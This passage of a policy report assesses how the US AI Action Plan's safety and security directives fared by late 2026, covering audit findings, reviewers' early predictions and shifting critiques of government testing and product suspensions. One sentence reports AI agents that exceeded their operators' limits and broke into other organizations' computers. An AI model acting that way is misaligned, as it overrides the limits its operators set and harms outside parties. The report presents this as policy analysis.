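"Completed" here means that the administration had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a program, whether or not the output worked. A recommendation to publish a security standard, for example, could count as completed once the agency published it, even if nobody followed it. Most of the evidence was guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces and similar outputs. The Wilson Center acknowledged this limit and found the record strongest where an agency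 could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

"Not publicly verifiable" is just as easy to misread, because it can cover work an agency did in secret, work it did without announcing it, and work it never started. This matters for the safety directives because several involve the military or the intelligence agencies.

A supporter can therefore say the administration had made visible progress on 59% of the recommendations, counting only the first two rows, and a critic can say it had finished 7%. Both figures cover the whole plan, which mostly concerns other subjects, so neither measures success on the twenty safety and security directives.

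The auditors did comment on related work in biosecurity. The White House had asked for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, but they found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement mechanisms it wanted. The plan's firm wording evidently did not guarantee action. The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations, which would at least distinguish secret work from work that nobody had begun.

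### How the early predictions turned out

Reviewers made few precise forecasts in July 2025, but some of their hopes and worries can be checked. Three of the hopes and worries in the table come from individual researchers at IAPS and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

| Reviewer | Hope or worry in July 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier | NIST would lack the people for its new tasks | Largely correct; CAISI's budget has not grown, and it has had trouble keeping a director |
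| Frazier | A turn in public opinion might make the White House abandon or change the plan | Policy changed, but mainly because of Mythos, and toward more testing |
| CNAS | CAISI would be able to attract talent with new confidence | Mostly disappointed; Collin Burns lost the director's job within a week |
| IAPS | The security directives might not get executive orders of their own | Trump signed an order and two memoranda on AI security in June 2026 |
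| IAPS | Agencies would need a group to coordinate the response to a major AI incident | Correct; no agency was clearly in charge after the summer's breaches |
| Transformer | The promised interpretability research might be little more than lip service | Undecided; AI Forge exists but has announced no awards |

DARPA also met one of IAPS's requests by including groups of interacting AI agents in AI Forge's first research agenda. The reviewers who complained about loss of control had identified a real gap. Three federal agencies did not publish guidance on agents that exceed their operators' limits until fifteen months after the plan, when such agents had already broken into other organizations' computers.

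Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, thought advances in AI's cyber abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient. But they added that the administration had strayed from the plan in responding to the cyber threat, which left markets uncertain.

### Reviewers who changed their emphasis

Dean Ball's criticism is the most striking because he helped draft the plan. In June 2026, he argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* that voluntary testing had become involuntary licensing in practice. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. The same month, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to the Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI had just limited the release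 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so his new employer had a direct interest in the matter. His main complaint is still fair, and people with no such interest have made it too.

Frazier also became more critical, having seen a new consensus in 2025 around "innovation with speed bumps", in which AI development would continue with occasional checks. By May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein were complaining that the White House could not settle on even a mild check. They warned that without an orderly process, officials would overreact to the next scare. The export controls on Fable 5 came 17 days later. By then Trump had signed the order after all, but its framework was not due until August, so officials still had no agreed procedure.

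Frazier noted in 2025 that the Atlantic Council had called the plan "deliberative and thorough." The council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* later warned that the government could suspend a company's main product under criteria the public had never seen. It called for a law that would bind both this administration and future ones.

None of them said they had been wrong about the directives themselves. In 2025, reviewers mostly worried that the government would do too little with its test results. After June 2026, many also worried that it would act suddenly and without rules. A law that specified which results justify which actions would address both worries.

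Congress has not passed one, and the White House has relied on further promises from companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
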